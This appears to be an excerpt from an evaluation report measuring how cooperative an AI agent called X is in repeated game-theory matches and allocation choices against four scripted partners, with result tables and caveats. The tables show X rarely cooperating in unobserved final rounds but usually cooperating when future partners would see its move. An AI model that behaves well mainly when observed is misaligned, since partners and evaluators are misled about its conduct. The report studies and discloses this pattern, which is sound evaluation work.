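| **Objective:** cooperated in the last round, unseen | 6 of 40 | 0.07 to 0.29 | Tit for tat |
| **Objective:** the same, partner's points discarded | 5 of 40 | 0.05 to 0.26 | Tit for tat |
| **Objective:** the same, next partners will see | 30 of 40 | 0.60 to 0.86 | Tit for tat |
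| **Outcome:** welfare index, total payoff | 0.59 | 0.55 to 0.63 | K, L, M, N |
| **Outcome:** welfare index, lower payoff | 0.51 | 0.46 to 0.56 | K, L, M, N |
| **Outcome:** gain in total-payoff index over the earlier version | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.11 | K, L, M, N |

The range for the welfare weight comes from the two prices between which X switched from usually giving to usually not giving. X gave in seven of eight choices at a price of 0.75 and in one of eight at a price of 1. The Wilson intervals for the rate of giving are 0.53 to 0.98 at the lower price and 0.02 to 0.47 at the higher one, so X probably gives more than half the time at the lower price and less than half the time at the higher one.

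On these figures, X cooperates until a partner exploits it, then usually retaliates, and loses little to a defector. It is therefore cooperative towards these scripts by the policy-based definition. The allocation choices suggest strong concern for others, but an agent with a weight of 0.75 should have cooperated in the last round, and X rarely did unless future partners would see its move. X also cooperated about as often when cooperating helped nobody. The report should give both results for the objective and state that no single weight fits them, because an average would not describe X in either setting.

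The outcome score needs a breakdown by partner.

| Partner | Index with X | Index with the earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| K | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| L | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| M | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| N | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Most of the improvement comes from matches with L. A company whose agents will mainly deal with M or N has little reason to prefer X on this evidence.

Differences of this size between partners are realistic. Cassel and colleagues measured how considerately five models treated other models in seven simulated workplaces, for example whether they comforted a distressed subagent or gave up a place in a queue. Within a single setting, one model's rate of considerate behaviour varied by up to 75 percentage points depending on the model it dealt with. The intervals in the report cover chance variation between matches with the same partners but not variation from the choice of partners, and four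 partners are too few to estimate how X would do with agents in general.
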